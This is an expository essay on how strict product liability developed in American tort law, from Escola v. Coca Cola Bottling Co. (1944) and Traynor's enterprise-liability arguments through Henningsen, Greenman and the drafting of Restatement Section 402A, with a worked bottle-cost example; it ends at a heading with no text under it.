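# The origins of strict product liability in the United States, from Escola (1944) to Section 402A (1965)

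## How injured consumers had to prove their case before strict liability

Strict product liability is the rule that a company must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, whether or not the company was careless. It is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. American courts adopted the rule in the 1960s, some twenty years after a California case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. In that case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, Chief Justice Phil Gibson (1944) upheld the waitress's award under the older law of negligence. His colleague Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wrote separately to argue that strict liability should replace negligence as the test.

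### Negligence and warranty

In 1944 a person hurt by a product could sue on either of two grounds. The first was negligence, which required the injured person to prove that the maker had acted carelessly or omitted a reasonable precaution, and that this caused the injury. The evidence was usually inside the maker's factory, which the consumer had never seen.

A warranty is a promise about the quality of goods, which the seller may state or the law may imply. By the 1940s, courts held that an ordinary sale included an implied promise that the goods were fit for their usual purpose and safe to use. The buyer did not have to prove that the seller had been careless, so a California shopkeeper could be liable to a customer for a defect that no shopkeeper could have found.

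Consumers who sued for breach of warranty had to satisfy the rules of commercial contracts. The main one was privity, the requirement of a direct contract between the two parties. A shopper had a contract with the store but normally not with the manufacturer, and a guest, a child or an employee often had no contract with either. Joel Scheer, writing in the *Hofstra Law Review*, notes that privity often left the consumer with a claim only against the financially weakest business in the chain of distribution. The buyer also had to notify the seller of the breach within a reasonable time. That rule makes sense between merchants, but William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of the mid-century, called it "a booby-trap for the unwary" in injury cases, in a passage reprinted in CALI's textbook chapter *Strict Products Liability*. An injured person who has not yet seen a lawyer does not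 think of writing to a distant company. A seller could also disclaim the warranty altogether in the contract of sale.

### Who could sue the maker

On the standard account, the privity requirement had once blocked negligence claims as well, beginning with the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* in 1842. A mail-coach driver whose coach collapsed could not sue the man who had supplied it, because the supplier's contract was with the postmaster general. American courts are supposed to have adopted this rule, then made exceptions for poisons and other things dangerous in themselves, until a New York case broadened the exceptions so much that they displaced the rule.

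That case concerned Donald MacPherson, who bought a Buick from a dealer. The car collapsed under him when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection, which Buick had not made, would have revealed the bad wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care although it had sold him nothing. A maker has that duty "irrespective of contract" if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. Cardozo observed that Buick's argument would protect only the dealer, the one person who was almost certain not to use the car. He listed bottles of aerated water among the products that earlier New York decisions had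 treated as dangerous if badly made.

In *MacPherson*, Cardozo allowed more people to sue, but they still had to prove negligence. MacPherson would have lost if Buick had made a proper inspection and found nothing wrong. The decision also did not change warranty law, where the privity requirement still barred most claims against anyone but the immediate seller. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) finds that New York's own mid-level appeal courts often read the decision too narrowly over the next thirty years, while courts elsewhere embraced it more quickly. California's Supreme Court had accepted its principle by the time of *Escola*.

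In *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, Alexandra Lahav (2023) examined reported state cases from 1850 to 1916 and concluded that the standard account of privity as a barrier to suit is wrong. Manufacturers repeatedly raised the privity defense, she found, and courts routinely ignored or rejected it. Before 1916, 110 state cases mention *Winterbottom*, but most have nothing to do with products; many concern services such as title searches and telegrams. Only twenty-five involve products, even on a loose definition that includes livestock and buildings. Twelve of those arose outside employment. Courts rejected privity in seven of the twelve, in suits over mislabeled medicine, furniture, carriages, boilers and soap. They upheld it in four, mostly over buildings and installed equipment, and endorsed it in a fifth, about diseased sheep, which was decided mainly on causation. In the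 thirteen cases about injured workers, seven claims went ahead and six failed for lack of privity.

In total, fourteen decisions went against privity and eleven for it, a much closer split than "routinely" suggests. The pattern is more persuasive than the total, because the court rejected the privity defense in every one of these cases about mass-produced goods outside the workplace, even when the injured person lost for another reason. Lahav also points to *Thomas v. Winchester*, an 1852 New York case in which a woman nearly died after a seller packaged the poison belladonna as dandelion extract. She won against the packager even though her family had bought the jar's contents from a local druggist, and later state courts cited her case far more often than *Winterbottom*.

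Van Detta objects that this evidence leaves out much of what intermediate courts did, and that most of the trial judges' unpublished dismissals can no longer be found. A case that a trial judge dismissed for lack of privity, and that the plaintiff could not afford to appeal, would not appear in the count. Lahav also did not study the federal courts systematically. In 1903, one of them called privity the established rule throughout the English-speaking world, though it allowed a worker who had lost his leg to a threshing machine to sue under an exception. It seems safest to say that manufacturers could sometimes win on privity, and that the defense was weakest for ordinary consumer goods.

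### What they had to prove

If Lahav is even roughly right, proving carelessness was a harder obstacle for most consumers than privity. In one of her cases, F. M. Hasbrouck was washing with a bar of Armour & Co. soap when a needle buried in it ran into his palm, with "the most serious consequences, including paralysis and disability." In 1909 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Armour's privity argument and held that the company owed a duty of care to the people who used its soap. Hasbrouck still lost, because the court thought the possibility of a needle falling into the mixture was so remote that Armour did not have to guard against it. Under strict liability, he would have had to prove only that the soap was defective when it left the factory and that the defect hurt him.

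Food was the one large field where courts had begun to hold makers liable without proof of negligence. In 1908, New Jersey's highest court let Sara Tomlinson sue Armour after she fell ill from canned ham, reasoning that neither grocer nor customer could test the contents of a sealed can without eating them, but the duty it recognized was still a duty to be careful. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had brought public anger over the meatpacking industry to a head in 1906. Against that background, a number of courts over the next decades held food makers to a warranty that reached the consumer directly. They used legal fictions to get around the privity requirement. Some judges said that the warranty traveled with the goods, others that the dealer had silently assigned his claim to the customer, and others that the customer was an intended beneficiary of the contract between maker and dealer.

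The Texas Supreme Court abandoned the fictions in 1942. C. K. Capps had bought a summer sausage from a retail merchant in March 1939. Jacob E. Decker & Sons had processed the sausage and sold it to the merchant wrapped in cellophane. The jury found that the sausage was poisonous when Decker processed it, but that Decker had not been negligent. The court, led by Chief Justice Alexander, still held the company liable. In a companion decision the same day, Alexander explained that the holding did not rest on any supposed negligence. California's Supreme Court had protected consumers of food in a similar way in 1939, but no comparable rule covered ladders, cars or glass bottles.

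### Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.

Gladys Escola was a waitress at Tiny's Waffle Shop in Merced, California. She was injured during the dinner shift on August 21, 1941, according to Geistfeld's history of the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (2003). The Coca Cola Bottling Company of Fresno had delivered several cases of bottles, which had stood under and behind the counter for at least thirty-six hours. Escola lifted the top case onto an ice cream cabinet about three feet from the refrigerator and began moving the bottles into it one at a time. She moved three without trouble, but the fourth was about eighteen inches from the case when, she testified, "it exploded in my hand." It broke into two jagged pieces and made a deep cut about five inches long, severing blood vessels, nerves and muscles in her thumb and palm. The scar stayed painful and left her partly unable to do her job.

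Workers' compensation paid Escola $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages. A warranty claim was unlikely to help her, because her employer had bought the bottle. She sued the bottler for negligence but had almost no evidence. A restaurant employee had thrown away the broken pieces soon after the accident, leaving only a diagram of where the glass had fractured. One of the bottler's drivers testified that he had seen other bottles explode and did not know why. Her lawyers then told the court that they could show no specific act of negligence and would rely entirely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident. The jury awarded her $2,900, and the bottler appealed.

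Gibson wrote that the doctrine applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury and the accident is of a type that does not ordinarily happen without the defendant's negligence. Other courts had disagreed about whether the doctrine covers exploding bottles. Gibson cited seven decisions that had applied it and eleven that had refused or leaned against it, but declined to discuss their reasoning.

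Control was an obvious difficulty because the bottle had been out of the company's hands for a day and a half. Gibson held that control at the time of the alleged negligence was enough, provided the plaintiff first proved that the bottle's condition had not changed since. She needed evidence from which a jury could reasonably infer that nothing had damaged the bottle at the restaurant and that everyone there, including her, had handled it carefully, but she did not have to exclude every remote possibility. A fellow employee had testified that the bottle did not strike the case, the door or another bottle. Since sound bottles do not ordinarily explode when handled carefully, this one must have been defective when the company delivered it.

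That established a defect but not negligence. Gibson still had to show that bottles are not ordinarily defective unless the bottler has been careless, and he did not know whether the company had put in too much gas, the glass was flawed, or both. Negligence was easy to infer from an overcharge, because the company alone filled the bottles and it is common knowledge that overcharging does not usually happen without negligence. It was nearly as easy to infer from a visible flaw in the glass, because a reasonable inspection would have caught it.

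It was harder to infer negligence from an invisible flaw. Gibson relied on testimony from a chemical engineer at the Owens-Illinois Glass Company, whose subsidiary made the bottles. Every three hours the glassmaker took a sample from each mold, about one bottle in 600, and held it for a minute at an internal pressure of 450 pounds per square inch. The normal pressure in a Coca-Cola bottle was below 50. The glassmaker also tested samples for thermal shock. The engineer called the tests "pretty near" infallible, and Gibson inferred that a new bottle was unlikely to reach the bottler with a flaw that a visual inspection would miss.

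This is the weakest step in the opinion. Testing one bottle in 600 is a good way to catch a bad mold, but it is much weaker evidence about a chance flaw in one of the other 599. The bottler also refilled used bottles without repeating the pressure test, and Gibson did not say whether this bottle was new or used. He reasoned that hidden flaws presumably do not develop in use, and that if they do, the bottler must test for them or, if testing is not commercially practicable, stop reusing bottles. Under this reasoning, the company was negligent whether or not the flaw developed in use.

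The bottler offered evidence that it regulated and checked the pressure in its bottles and visually inspected the glass at several stages of the process. Gibson acknowledged the bottler's "considerable precaution" but held that the jury ordinarily decides whether such evidence dispels the inference of negligence. The jury had decided that it did not, and four other justices joined Gibson in affirming the award.

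A company could therefore prove that it followed careful procedures, face no evidence of a particular lapse, and still be found negligent, as the bottler was by the jury in Merced. Another jury could have believed the bottler on the same testimony, and the injured waitress would have lost. Under an earlier California decision, the judge had to take the question from the jury if the defendant's proof of care was clear and uncontradicted enough. With no bottle and no knowledge of bottling plants, she would have struggled to contradict such proof. Traynor argued in his separate opinion that if courts were going to hold manufacturers liable without real proof of negligence, they should do so openly.

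## Traynor's 1944 argument and the theory of enterprise liability

Traynor thought the bottler should pay Gladys Escola because its bottle was defective, however careful the company had been. Under his rule, a manufacturer "incurs an absolute liability" when a defect in an article injures someone, if it marketed the article knowing that people would use it without inspection. By "absolute" he meant what he would call "strict" liability in 1963, since the injured person still had to prove a defect. He made seven fairly distinct arguments in about seven pages, and some of them would justify a much broader rule than his.

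### Traynor's arguments

Traynor began by arguing that responsibility should fall wherever it would most reduce the hazards of defective products. A manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against others recurring, while the public cannot.

Traynor also argued that the cost of an injury may be "an overwhelming misfortune" for one person, and a needless one, because the manufacturer can insure against the risk and recover the expense through its prices. Lawyers call this risk spreading, in which many people each pay a little so that no victim bears the whole loss. Injuries strike individuals haphazardly, but Traynor called the risk constant and general. A waitress cannot know whether a bottle will explode in her hand, but a company that fills millions of bottles can estimate how many will explode in a year.

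Two of Traynor's arguments concerned proof. He argued that an injured person can seldom refute a company's evidence of care. Sometimes the manufacturer really was careful, and the defect came from a supplier's hidden mistake or a cause nobody could identify, but Traynor thought the injury mattered just as much in those cases. He also argued that courts, by leaving such cases to juries, were already imposing strict liability while calling it negligence.

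These two arguments are in tension, because one is that injured people lose when they cannot prove negligence and the other is that they win without proving it. Both could be true of different trials, which is a fair criticism of the law as it stood. But a judge who preferred the negligence rule could have concluded instead that courts should take more of these cases away from juries. The inconsistency was a reason to change the law, and Traynor needed his other arguments to show that strict liability was the right change.

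Traynor's argument about retailers was probably the hardest for a lawyer of the time to resist. A shop that had to pay a customer under the implied warranty could recover the money from the wholesaler or manufacturer under the warranty on its own purchase. The manufacturer could therefore end up paying after two or three lawsuits instead of one. Traynor called this procedure wasteful and wanted to let the injured person sue the manufacturer directly.

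That reasoning covers the shopkeeper's customer, but Escola had bought nothing. To include people like her, Traynor had to separate the warranty from the contract of sale. He pointed out that warranty lawsuits began as tort actions and that courts allowed contract actions only later. A New York court had also allowed recovery for wrongful death on a warranty claim, which it could not have done if the claim were purely contractual. He argued that if the law imposes the warranty to protect health and safety, it must protect people other than the dealer, who usually does not intend to use the product.

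Traynor also found support in food law. California made it a crime to sell adulterated food even if the seller had taken care, and the statute covered containers, including bottles. He thought it might well apply to a bottle that exploded because of a defect, though he did not rest his argument on that. Courts had also held food makers liable to consumers without proof of negligence, as in the Texas sausage case, and he saw no reason to treat dangerous defects in other goods differently. He acknowledged that the legislature had limited the criminal statute to food and its containers, which a more cautious judge might have taken as a reason to leave other products to the legislature.

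Traynor's last argument was historical. Craftsmen had once sold to people who could judge their work, but mass production had separated makers from buyers. Manufacturing processes were often secret, and few buyers had the means or skill to check a product themselves. Manufacturers had also used advertising and trademarks to encourage buyers to trust products without checking them. Because manufacturers had worked to win this trust, Traynor argued, their obligations should grow with it.

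In his final sentence, Traynor limited the rule to a product's safety "in normal and proper use" and excluded injuries that could not be traced to the product as it reached the market. Under this rule, Escola would still have needed her evidence about how the bottle had been handled, but she would have avoided the dispute over invisible flaws.

### Workers' compensation and the wider theory

Legal scholars had developed Traynor's point about insurance before 1944, drawing on workers' compensation statutes. Those statutes, enacted in the early twentieth century, made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Pushaw (2025), in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, identifies two ideas behind them: injuries to employees are a cost of doing business that the employer should bear, and the employer can spread that cost among its customers.

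Keating's *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (2001) traces these ideas from the statutes into tort law. In 1914 Jeremiah Smith, who favored the fault principle, warned that the statutes and fault-based tort law could not easily coexist. If justice required a trolley company to compensate its injured driver without proof of fault, it seemed to require the same for an injured passenger, whose fare helped pay for the driver's compensation. A stranger injured in the street had a stronger claim than the driver, because the stranger had neither joined the business nor gained directly from it. Smith also predicted that courts could go far toward abolishing the fault requirement by stretching *res ipsa loquitur*, which is close to what Traynor thought his colleagues were doing thirty years later.

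Another scholar, Young B. Smith, explained the mechanism in 1923 with the example of a workman who breaks his leg. The workman has no way to pass on any of the loss if he must bear it himself, but an employer held responsible for it buys insurance along with others in its industry and raises its prices slightly to cover the premium. Smith used this reasoning to defend the old rule that an employer must pay when its employees negligently injure other people in the course of their work.

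The general theory became known as enterprise liability. In Keating's formulation, an activity should bear the accident costs that are characteristic of it, and the people who benefit from the activity should share those costs. Charging the costs to the business is also called cost internalization, because the business must then account for the harm in its decisions and prices. Otherwise its goods sell for less than they really cost, and people buy more of them than they would at the full price.

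The legal historian George Priest credits two Yale law professors, Fleming James and Friedrich Kessler, with much of the work of extending the theory to products, in a 1985 account that Pushaw summarizes and defends. From the 1930s James argued that fault was a poor basis for deciding who should bear accident losses. He did not think the fault system deterred accidents, and he thought losses should move from victims, who were usually poor, to companies that could spread them. In a 1956 treatise with Fowler Harper, James collected many cases that departed from the fault requirement, which practicing lawyers could then cite. He also opposed limiting strict liability to food and products for intimate bodily use.

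James originally considered tax-funded social insurance the best way to distribute accident losses. His view poses a problem for basing manufacturers' liability on risk spreading alone, since the state can spread a loss over more people than a bottling company can. Holding the manufacturer liable requires a further reason, such as its control over the product or the fairness of making a business pay its own costs.

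In 1943 Kessler published an article on what he called contracts of adhesion, the standard forms that a large company writes and a buyer must accept to get the goods. He argued that courts still spoke of freedom of contract, although buyers had no real opportunity to bargain over clauses that disclaimed warranties or excluded payment for injuries. He wanted judges to control such terms through contract doctrines such as good faith. According to Priest, Kessler's criticism instead helped persuade lawyers that contract law was the wrong way to deal with injuries from products.

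Priest came to reject Kessler's picture of the market. In a 1981 study of 63 consumer warranties, he concluded that their terms depended mainly on whether the manufacturer or the consumer could prevent or insure against a loss more cheaply. He wanted buyers to be free to accept more of the risk in return for a lower price. Whatever its merits for buyers, that proposal does little for someone like Escola, who had not agreed to any terms or received a discount.

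Rabin (1996), in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, notes that neither James nor Kessler developed the argument that liability gives companies an incentive to make safer products. Traynor had presented that argument alongside risk spreading in 1944, as though the two were parts of a single argument.

### Ten million bottles

The figures in this example are invented, except for the $2,900 that the jury awarded Escola. Suppose a bottler sells ten million bottles a year and ten explode, each injuring one person who loses $2,900. The total loss is $29,000, or 0.29 cents a bottle. Suppose also that retesting used bottles would prevent eight of the ten injuries, saving $23,200.

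Under strict liability, the bottler pays for every injury, so it will retest if the tests cost $20,000 a year but not if they cost $30,000, because retesting would prevent $23,200 of harm. The bottler would make the same choice under a perfectly applied negligence rule, in which courts know all the figures and find it negligent only if it omits a test that costs less than the harm it would prevent. Skipping the $20,000 test would make the bottler liable for the $23,200 of harm, while skipping the $30,000 test would not be negligent.

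| Cost of retesting | Bottler's choice under either rule | Remaining losses | Who bears them under strict liability | Who bears them under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Retest | 2 injuries, $5,800 | The bottler and its customers | The 2 victims |
| $30,000 | Do not retest | 10 injuries, $29,000 | The bottler and its customers | The 10 victims |

The same number of bottles explode under both rules. In this case, strict liability changes only who bears the remaining losses, which is the effect of risk spreading, and adds those losses to the price of the drink, which could eventually affect how many bottles people buy.

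Real courts do not know all the figures. If only half of the victims could prove negligence, a bottler that skipped the $20,000 test would pay at most $14,500 in damages, so skipping it would save money. Under strict liability, the victims would not have to prove that retesting was worthwhile, and the bottler would have to work that out itself. Traynor's safety argument therefore depends heavily on his argument about proof, because strict liability can improve safety more when negligence is harder to prove.

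### Whether the theory has a limit

The bottles in the example were defective, but Priest's main objection to enterprise liability was that nothing in the theory requires a defect. Its premises are that manufacturers have more control over products than consumers do, that manufacturers can insure, and that businesses should bear the costs they cause. All of these seem to apply when a non-defective kitchen knife cuts someone. *Products Liability As Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 2017) quotes Priest's conclusion that the premises "do not incorporate any conceptual limit to manufacturer liability." He thought they led to absolute liability, meaning liability for every injury a product causes, and he considered that bad policy.

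Oregon's Supreme Court had raised a similar worry in 1965. It said the reasoning in Traynor's *Escola* opinion "proves too much" and would commit the court to strict liability in every future case where someone could distribute the loss.

Keating replies that enterprise liability covers only the characteristic risks of an activity, the kinds of injury that the activity makes appreciably more likely. For a product, a court has to decide whether an accident belongs to the business of making it or to the activity of using it. Keating's example is a steak knife, which has to be sharp to be useful. If its manufacturer had to pay for every cut, careful customers would subsidize careless ones through the price, and the manufacturer might start selling blunt knives. He therefore assigns ordinary cuts to the activity of using knives. He reaches the opposite result for a car whose soft frame collapses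 in a crash, because a car does not need a weak frame to be useful.

This is a good answer to the claim that the theory has no limit, because a principle that activities should bear *their own* costs requires someone to decide which costs those are. But the limit comes entirely from that principle, not from risk spreading. Suppose a coworker had dropped Escola's bottle and cracked it before she picked it up. Her injury would have been just as ruinous, and the bottler just as able to insure against it. Traynor would have denied her claim because the defect arose after the bottle left the bottler, but his insurance argument gives no reason to deny it. His safety argument does, at least roughly, because a bottler has little control over what happens in a restaurant.

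Rabin makes the related point that manufacturers of carving knives, bicycles and ladders can nearly always spread a loss better than the injured user can, but the user is often better placed to avoid the accident. Courts require a defect to keep manufacturers from paying for ordinary falls and cuts. Priest's objection therefore seems right about a theory that bases liability on risk spreading alone, but much weaker against one that also bases it on control of the risk.

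Keating considers it fairly easy to decide which risks are characteristic when a product departs from its maker's design, as a cracked bottle does. It is much harder when the complaint is about the design or the warnings, because the manufacturer's choices and the user's conduct both contribute to the accident.

### Victims' own insurance

The other main objection is that people can insure themselves. If health and disability policies already spread the cost of injuries, making manufacturers do it as well may be an expensive duplication. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* applies this objection to AI, arguing that a company's liability insurance routinely pays for injuries that the victims' own policies already cover, which makes compensation more expensive. Lawsuits add to the expense. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, whose work Pushaw endorses, estimate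 that the legal costs of product cases about equal the compensation plaintiffs receive. At that rate, delivering $29,000 to the ten bottle victims would cost roughly another $29,000. The comparison is not entirely fair to strict liability, because negligence suits have legal costs too, and the parties have to argue about carelessness as well as the defect.

In 1944 the objection would have had little force for Escola, whose workers' compensation had not covered her losses. Rabin, writing half a century later, accepted that the growth of health insurance had narrowed the difference between victims' and companies' ability to spread losses. But he noted that coverage was far from universal and that large gaps remained for lost income and pain and suffering.

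Croley and Hanson (1993), in *Rescuing the Revolution*, defended the early enterprise liability scholars, arguing that their instincts were right although their economics was unsophisticated. They argued in part that the market for consumers' own insurance does not work well enough to replace manufacturers' liability. Hanson and Logue (1990) had explained one reason in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*. They accepted that consumers have insurance against most of the risks of product accidents, but insurers rarely adjust a person's premium for which products she buys, how many, or how carefully she uses them, so someone who buys a case of dangerous bottles every week usually pays the same premium as someone who buys none.

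In the bottle example, the victims' insurers could cover the $29,000 and spread it. But the bottler would then have no financial reason to spend $20,000 on retesting unless someone could also hold it liable, and customers could learn nothing about the danger from its prices. This answer to the objection relies on deterrence and cost internalization, and largely concedes the point about spreading. It is also weaker if negligence law works well, since a bottler facing a perfectly applied negligence rule would retest anyway. Even then, the price of the drink would not include the cost of injuries that reasonable care does not prevent, so people might still buy too much of it.

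## How strict liability became law, 1960 to 1965

According to Pushaw, Traynor was still the only judge who had endorsed strict liability for products in general when William Prosser published "The Assault Upon the Citadel" in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1960. Within five years, California had adopted the rule, New Jersey had reached a similar result on different legal grounds, and the American Law Institute had included the rule in the most widely used summary of American tort law.

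### Prosser and Henningsen

The citadel in Prosser's title was privity. He traced the exceptions that courts had made to it since *Winterbottom v. Wright* and predicted that courts would eventually hold manufacturers strictly liable to consumers. If there was to be strict liability in tort, he wrote, it should be "declared outright, without an illusory contract mask" (quoted in Henderson and Twerski, 1993, *Will a New Restatement Help Settle Troubled Waters*). He objected to warranty mostly on practical grounds, because it brought commercial rules about notice and disclaimers with it.

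In May 1960, New Jersey's Supreme Court dropped the privity requirement but still treated the manufacturer's liability as a matter of warranty. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth in 1955 as a Mother's Day present for his wife, Helen. Ten days after the dealer delivered it, when it had 468 miles on it, she was driving at a little over 20 miles an hour on a smooth highway and heard a loud noise under the hood. The steering wheel spun in her hands and the car turned sharply into a brick wall. The front of the car was so badly damaged that nobody could say which part had failed, although an insurance inspector thought that something between the steering wheel and the front wheels must have dropped off or broken.

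The trial judge dismissed the Henningsens' negligence claims for lack of proof. Escola's evidence had also disappeared, but her negligence claim had reached a jury. The Henningsens won on implied warranty instead, against both the dealer and the manufacturer, Chrysler.

Chrysler argued on appeal that it had sold the car to the dealer and had no contract with the Henningsens. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc*, Justice Francis (1960) replied that the privity requirement belonged to a time when makers and buyers met face to face over simple goods. He held that when a manufacturer puts a new car on the market and promotes it to the public, an implied warranty that the car is reasonably fit for use goes with it to the final purchaser. Most earlier decisions extending such a warranty had concerned food and drugs. Francis saw no rational basis for distinguishing between "a fly in a bottle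 of beverage and a defective automobile," and thought the car was, if anything, the stronger case. He wanted the loss to fall on those who could control the danger or distribute the losses fairly, a position very close to Traynor's in 1944.

The other obstacle was a clause on the back of the order form, in 65 lines of fine print that Henningsen had not read. It disclaimed all other warranties and promised only to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. The owner had to ship the part to the factory at his own expense, and Chrysler would decide whether it was defective. Francis asked how a buyer could use this remedy after a crash had made it impossible to identify the part. The terms came from the industry's trade association, so a buyer could not easily have found better ones from another member. The court held the disclaimer void as against public policy. Odgers, in *Sales*,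 a law review note on the decision, adds that the warranty extended to the buyer's family and to anyone else using the car with his consent.

Francis acknowledged that only a minority of states had abandoned privity so far. He also had to work around New Jersey's sales act, which allowed the parties to vary an implied warranty by express agreement. A court that still called this liability a warranty could expect the same difficulty with other rules of sales law, and the notice rule soon caused it in California.

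### Greenman v. Yuba Power Products

William Greenman saw a retailer demonstrate the Shopsmith, a power tool that worked as a saw, a drill and a wood lathe, and he studied the manufacturer's brochure. His wife bought him one for Christmas in 1955. Two years later he bought the attachments for using it as a lathe and began turning a large piece of wood into a chalice. He had worked on it several times without difficulty when the wood flew out of the machine and hit him on the forehead, seriously injuring him.

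Greenman's expert witnesses testified that the set screws holding parts of the machine together were inadequate. They said the screws let normal vibration move the tailstock, which supports one end of the wood, until the wood came free. They also described more secure ways to fasten the parts that would have prevented the accident. The jury found for the retailer but awarded Greenman $65,000 against the manufacturer, Yuba Power Products.

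The trial judge had let the jury consider two claims against Yuba, negligence and breach of an express warranty. The warranty claim depended on statements in the brochure, including one that "every component has positive locks" to hold its adjustments. California's sales statute required notice within a reasonable time, and Yuba objected that Greenman had waited about ten and a half months to give it. Nobody could tell which claim had persuaded the jury, so Yuba argued that the verdict could not stand if the statute barred the warranty claim.

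In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, Traynor (1963) wrote for a unanimous court that the notice rule was meant for the parties to a sale and was not appropriate for an injured consumer suing a manufacturer he had never dealt with. To explain why, he quoted Prosser's description of the rule as a booby-trap. Lower courts in California had assumed in four cases that such a consumer had to give notice, but Traynor said they had not considered the distinction.

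That was enough to decide the appeal, since the evidence supported both claims and the notice rule no longer barred either. But Traynor went further, writing that Greenman had not needed an express warranty because a manufacturer "is strictly liable in tort" when it markets an article, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect injures someone. The sentence nearly repeats the one in *Escola*, with "strictly liable" in place of "absolute liability." It was enough for Greenman to prove that he was using the Shopsmith as its maker intended, and that a defect he did not know about had made it unsafe for that use and injured him.

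Traynor justified moving the claim from warranty to tort by relying on changes courts had already made to warranty law. They had stopped requiring a contract between the manufacturer and the injured person. They had recognized that the law imposed the liability whether or not the manufacturer agreed to it, and in cases such as *Henningsen* they had refused to let manufacturers limit it. Traynor concluded from these changes that the liability belonged to tort. The rules of commercial warranty would therefore apply to injured consumers only if those rules served the purposes of strict liability. He cited decisions about a grinding wheel, a vaccine, a skirt, hair dye and an airplane, among other products, to show how far courts had already extended the liability beyond food.

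Traynor wrote that the court "need not recanvass the reasons" for strict liability, and he referred the reader to the earlier decisions, Harper and James's treatise, Prosser's article and his own opinion in *Escola*. He stated that the purpose of the rule was to make manufacturers, rather than the injured "who are powerless to protect themselves," bear the cost of injuries from defective products. Warranties served that purpose "fitfully at best," he wrote, and Greenman had been able to prove one only because he had read and relied on the brochure.

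Traynor's brevity seems unfortunate. His 1944 arguments did not all support the same rule, and the court adopted them by citation without saying which ones set the rule's limits. The facts did not require the court to decide this either. Traynor himself thought the jury could reasonably have found Yuba negligent, so *Greenman* is not an example of a careful manufacturer paying for a defect it could not have prevented. Chief Justice Gibson, who had decided *Escola* on negligence nineteen years earlier, joined the opinion without comment.

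### Retailers

*Greenman* did not settle whether retailers were strictly liable, because Greenman had asked the court to reopen the verdict in the retailer's favor only if he lost his award against Yuba. Fifteen months later, Traynor (1964) took up the question in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.*

Chester Vandermark's new Ford had gone about 1,500 miles when it pulled to the right on a freeway and hit a light post, seriously injuring him and his sister. An expert testified that a piston in the braking system had failed to slide back far enough, which made the brakes apply themselves. The trial judge struck the expert's testimony about what could have caused the piston to fail because no direct evidence showed which cause had occurred. Traynor held that circumstantial evidence could prove a defect, particularly when the crash had destroyed the means of proving it directly.

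Ford argued that the car might have been sound when it left the company. The car had passed through two other dealers before reaching Maywood Bell Ford, which removed the power steering unit and sold the car to Vandermark. Traynor replied that the manufacturer of a finished product is responsible for its defects whatever their source. Ford relied on its dealers for the final inspections and adjustments, so it could not escape liability by blaming them.

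Maywood Bell relied on late notice and on a contract clause much like Chrysler's, but Traynor held that neither mattered in tort. He wrote that retailers and manufacturers belong to a single "producing and marketing enterprise," which should pay when a defective product hurts someone. A retailer might be the only business the injured person could reasonably reach. It might also inspect the product or press the manufacturer to make it safer. He saw no injustice to the retailer, because it could work out with the manufacturer how to share the cost as they continued to do business.

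This is slightly at odds with *Escola*, in which Traynor had called it wasteful for a shop to pay the customer and then recover the money from its supplier. After *Vandermark* an injured person could at least sue the manufacturer directly, and Traynor evidently expected the two businesses to divide the cost between themselves. That is plausible for a Ford dealer but much less so for a shop whose supplier has gone out of business, which is also when the injured person is most likely to sue the shop.

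### The drafting of Section 402A

Meanwhile, Prosser was drafting the second Restatement of Torts, which could spread the rule beyond California. Restatements are summaries of judge-made law published by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. They bind a court only if it adopts them. Prosser was the Reporter, or chief drafter, and his advisers included Traynor and Fleming James.

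The first Restatement contained no strict liability for products. Cantú (1989), in *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, traces the new section through its drafts. The 1961 draft applied only to food for human consumption. In 1962 Prosser added products for "intimate bodily use," such as cigarettes, clothing, soap, hair dye and permanent-wave solution. Neither draft would have covered a Shopsmith or a Plymouth. In *Vandermark*, Traynor cited the 1962 draft to support his rulings on retailers and notice, although the case involved a car.

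The version that the ALI approved in 1964 and published in 1965 applied to "any product." Cantú, drawing on earlier work by Herbert Titus, suggests that Prosser chose the wider wording so that the Restatement would not be outdated before publication. After *Greenman*, a section covering only food and soap would already have been behind California law.

### What the rule requires

Section 402A, as reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes a seller liable for physical harm to a user or consumer, or to that person's property, if the product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to either. This is wider than the rule in *Greenman*, which mentioned only injury to a human being. It still excludes purely financial losses, so the owner of a lathe that did not work would have to rely on the law of sales.

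The seller must be in the business of selling such products. Manufacturers, wholesalers and shops qualify, but someone who sells his old lathe to a neighbor does not. The seller must also expect the product to reach the user without substantial change, and it must actually do so. Traynor had proposed much the same limit in 1944.

The second half of Section 402A removes the seller's two traditional defenses, lack of negligence and lack of privity. A seller is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care," and even to people who bought nothing from it. Gladys Escola, Helen Henningsen and William Greenman had all been using products that someone else had bought.

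The drafters did not define "defective," or say whether a product could be defective when it matched its maker's own design. In a caveat printed with the rule, they also took no position on injuries to people who were neither users nor consumers, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, or on the liability of companies that make component parts. Henderson and Twerski list other questions that courts later had to work out, including how the rule applied to rented goods, used goods and transactions that combine a sale and a service.

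Abraham (2016), in *Prosser's The Fall of the Citadel*, offers a good explanation for the gaps. Prosser had spent his career attacking rules, such as privity, under which a defendant owed the injured person no duty. Abraham argues that Prosser was mainly trying to get rid of privity and that strict liability was the result, so its exact scope mattered less to him. The text fits this account, since it is precise about which defenses it abolishes but vague about what a defect is.

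### The reasons in comment c

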